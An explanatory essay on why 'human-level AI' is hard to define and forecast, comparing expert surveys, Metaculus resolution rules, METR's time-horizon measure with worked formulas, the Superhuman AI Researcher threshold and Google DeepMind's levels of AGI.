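In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and other experts when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2040. Taken literally, the survey's wording sets a low standard for skilled work, because a typical human can't remove an appendix. Respondents presumably compared the machine with a typical surgeon instead.

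Katja Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard in their surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. They ask some respondents when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

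| Event | Standard | Survey | Median date for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human professions | As good as a typical human | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Better and cheaper than workers at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Better and cheaper than workers in every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the last two dates is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. A more likely explanation is that they asked the second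 group about particular occupations, such as surgeon, before asking about all of them. Thinking about a real job may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

Even with the same definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. A survey can ask for the year when the chance reaches 50 percent, or for the chance that the event happens by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such differences can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years. The answers also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The shared direction of these changes is better evidence about researchers' opinions than either date.

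In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents answered when GPT-4 was among the best models, so the dates they gave now mainly show what researchers expected then.

### How a forecasting site decides that AGI has arrived

Each question on the forecasting website Metaculus needs rules for deciding when the event has happened. One question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. The system must also do well on a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A stricter question adds harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and requires the system to assemble a model car from its parts.

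These rules make it fairly clear what would settle the question, but they can give odd results. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't put the car together wouldn't count under the stricter rules, and one that passed every test might still be unable to do an office job. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts under such rules have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the rules require robotics. Forecasters therefore expect AI to pass the listed tests soon, which people often report as a forecast of AGI.

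### Whether human-level AI already exists

Some researchers think AI has already reached human level, which would leave nothing to forecast. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February. They point out that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real people. Language models had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

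This evidence mixes two standards, since the Turing test compares a model with ordinary people and the Olympiad compares it with some of the most gifted. The 73 percent result is also strange, because a model can't be more human than a human. The judges must have relied on poor clues.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. The difference matters because AI companies often use "AGI" for a system that can do most economically valuable work, and a model that can discuss any subject may not be able to do that work.

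People who deny that AI has reached human level usually accept that models have done these things. They make the four choices that "human-level" leaves open in a different way:

| Choice | Those who say it exists | Those who deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Which people | Ordinary people, with experts' feats as further evidence | Well-educated adults, or employees who meet their employer's standard |
| Which tasks | Conversation, exams, proofs, writing | Whole jobs, long-term memory, unfamiliar situations |
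| What conditions | Self-contained questions | Work that someone can use as it stands |
| How to combine results | Many successes are enough, since people have gaps too | One serious gap can be enough to fail |

The six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work failed because she required results the organisation could use. Similarly, in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, strengths don't make up for missing abilities.

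*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It did not hold under Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' test or a definition based on learning new skills. Under an economic definition, the answer was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones scored the claim alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The result for learning new skills might be different now that models can complete the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

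Another objection is that the comparison itself is invalid. Engineers built language models to predict text, so the same behaviour may not show the same intelligence in a model as in a person. This is a reason for caution about what goes on inside a model, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a model can do their job.

Agreeing on a definition would settle much of this dispute, but some disagreement about the future would remain. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

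### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, instead of asking whether AI is human-level. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the AI succeeds at 50% of the time.

METR measures how long a task takes by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, giving them the same instructions as the AI and asking them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is two hours, the square root of one times four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 of these tasks and found that METR had typically collected about four attempts at each.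 For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few valid results and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable AI, and $\beta$ is how steeply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50 percent chance, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $t$ is in minutes, $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the horizon is $2^5$, or 32 minutes. If we require 80 percent success instead, it is about 6 minutes.

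An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

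### From 27 hours to a working month

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To reach that length from 27 hours, the horizon has to double about 2.6 times:

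$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{167}{27} \approx 9.5\text{ months}$$

If the trend continues, the horizon will reach a working month around the start of September 2027. That date depends heavily on the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it gave a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the same growth would take about 18 months.

The starting point is uncertain too. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours but could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, she predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

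ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. METR's times leave out people who failed, and counting those failures makes the horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. If METR consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would move the date when the horizon reaches a working month by about four months.

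Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling may represent more progress in one part of the range than in another.

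The biggest difficulty is applying the result to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite standard of success, and its human testers are as new to each project as the AI is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. For the same models at 80 percent success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

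This is good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can replace an employee for three days. The exact ratios are less reliable, because Naam estimated METR's horizons from Epoch AI's index and some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. If more than a fifth are impossible, no system could reach an 80 percent success rate. But the gap also appears at a lower standard, since OpenAI's agents finish slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them.

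### Why no time horizon is the human one

A month is convenient for the calculation but arbitrary as a threshold for human-level AI. We could just as well choose a working year, which the horizon would pass about 13 months later at the same rate. People don't have an unlimited horizon to compare AI against either, because they also fail more often at longer tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits METR's curve to the results of its human testers. The testers succeeded at about 22 percent of 16-hour tasks, and the curve implies about 3 percent for month-long tasks. (That figure seems to count all 720 hours in a month. For 167 working hours, the curve gives roughly 7 percent.) If human-level AI had to succeed at month-long tasks half the time, METR's human testers would not meet the standard. GPT-5 had a longer 50 percent horizon than the testers, but it was less reliable than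 they were on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

The post therefore proposes measuring the longest task at which AI is still at least as reliable as people. If the curve for AI has values $\alpha_A$ and $\beta_A$, and the curve for people has $\alpha_H$ and $\beta_H$, they cross where

$$\log_2 t = \frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_H}{\beta_A - \beta_H}$$

Suppose we measure time in hours, the AI's values are 1.2 and 1.0, and people's are 0.4 and 0.6. The AI's 50 percent horizon is 2.3 hours, and it is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than 4 hours. If its $\beta$ improves to 0.7, its 50 percent horizon rises only to 3.3 hours, but the curves now cross at 256 hours instead of 4. If its $\beta$ falls to 0.6, the curves never cross, and the AI is more reliable than people at every task length.

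On this measure, AI's horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and one projection had AI overtaking METR's testers at every task length in September 2026. If people could succeed at 80 percent of the 16-hour tasks, the projected date would be April 2027. This defines human level better than an arbitrary number of hours does, but it depends on a poor human baseline. METR believes that its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, whereas an employee on a month-long project has a salary to earn and colleagues to ask. The measure is also very sensitive. At 256 hours in the example, both the AI and the people succeed only about 1 percent of the time, so matching human reliability there would have little practical value.

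### Naming the effect instead

We could avoid the question of what counts as human-level by forecasting an effect we care about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks when AI will be able to take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI becomes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition specifies which people AI is compared with and at what work. It also lets AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses, and it doesn't require skills that AI research doesn't need.

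In November, all the forecasters in the group predicted that this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The forecast is therefore no more reliable than that estimate, which is rather uncertain. A company could pass the threshold without dismissing anyone, if people and AI together did better research than AI alone.

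Other groups use effects as warning signs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, but people already dispute whether its models have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR (2026) separately evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

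Economic transformation is a broader threshold, often described as a change as great as the industrial revolution. AI might cause it without being human-level in every respect. An AI that could do only 80 percent of jobs would still cause enormous disruption. Conversely, an AI that matched people at everything might change the economy very little if it cost far more than they do. We may recognise this threshold only after passing it, when it is too late to prepare. Reaching it depends on laws, investment and customers as well as on what AI can do.

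### Levels of AGI and the ability to adapt

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, replace a single threshold with a series of grades:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults |
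| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 percent |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues assign a system a level for either a narrow task or a wide range of cognitive tasks. A chess program can be superhuman at chess, while a general system is "Competent AGI" only if it reaches level 2 on most cognitive tasks. They placed ChatGPT at level 1. Each level specifies which people to compare the system with, and a system can be superhuman at some tasks without changing its overall level. But someone still has to list the tasks and decide how many count as "most", so two evaluators could disagree about the level of today's models.

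Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system adapts. François Chollet measures how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things people can't. They argue that the time a system takes to learn a new task is a clear measure of progress, whereas testing everything it can already do would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

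Adaptation is worth measuring because it affects whether AI can take up work that nobody trained it for. However, Goldfeder and colleagues still need a list of tasks, since someone has to decide which ones are important. Adaptation can also be a misleading guide to present ability. A system that learns slowly but already knows medicine and law may be more useful today than one that learns quickly and knows neither.

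Someone choosing between these measures should start with what they want to know:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| What do AI researchers expect? | A survey that defines the event |
| When will a system pass certain tests? | A forecasting question with fixed rules |
| How quickly is AI improving at self-contained software tasks? | METR's time horizon |
| Is AI more reliable than people at tasks of a given length? | Both success rates, with well-motivated people |
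| Could AI research continue without people? | The Superhuman AI Researcher threshold |
| When will AI change most people's work and income? | A threshold for economic transformation |
| How does AI rank among skilled adults? | Levels of AGI |
| Can AI take up unfamiliar work? | A test of adaptation |

The phrase "human-level AI" is still useful because it is short, familiar and easy to understand. Someone who hears that experts expect it within ten years learns that AI may soon affect nearly every kind of work, which is more than most people would learn from a time horizon of 167 hours. The phrase does little harm in a conversation about whether to take AI seriously, but it is too vague for a law, a contract or a bet, where people need to know exactly what would count.
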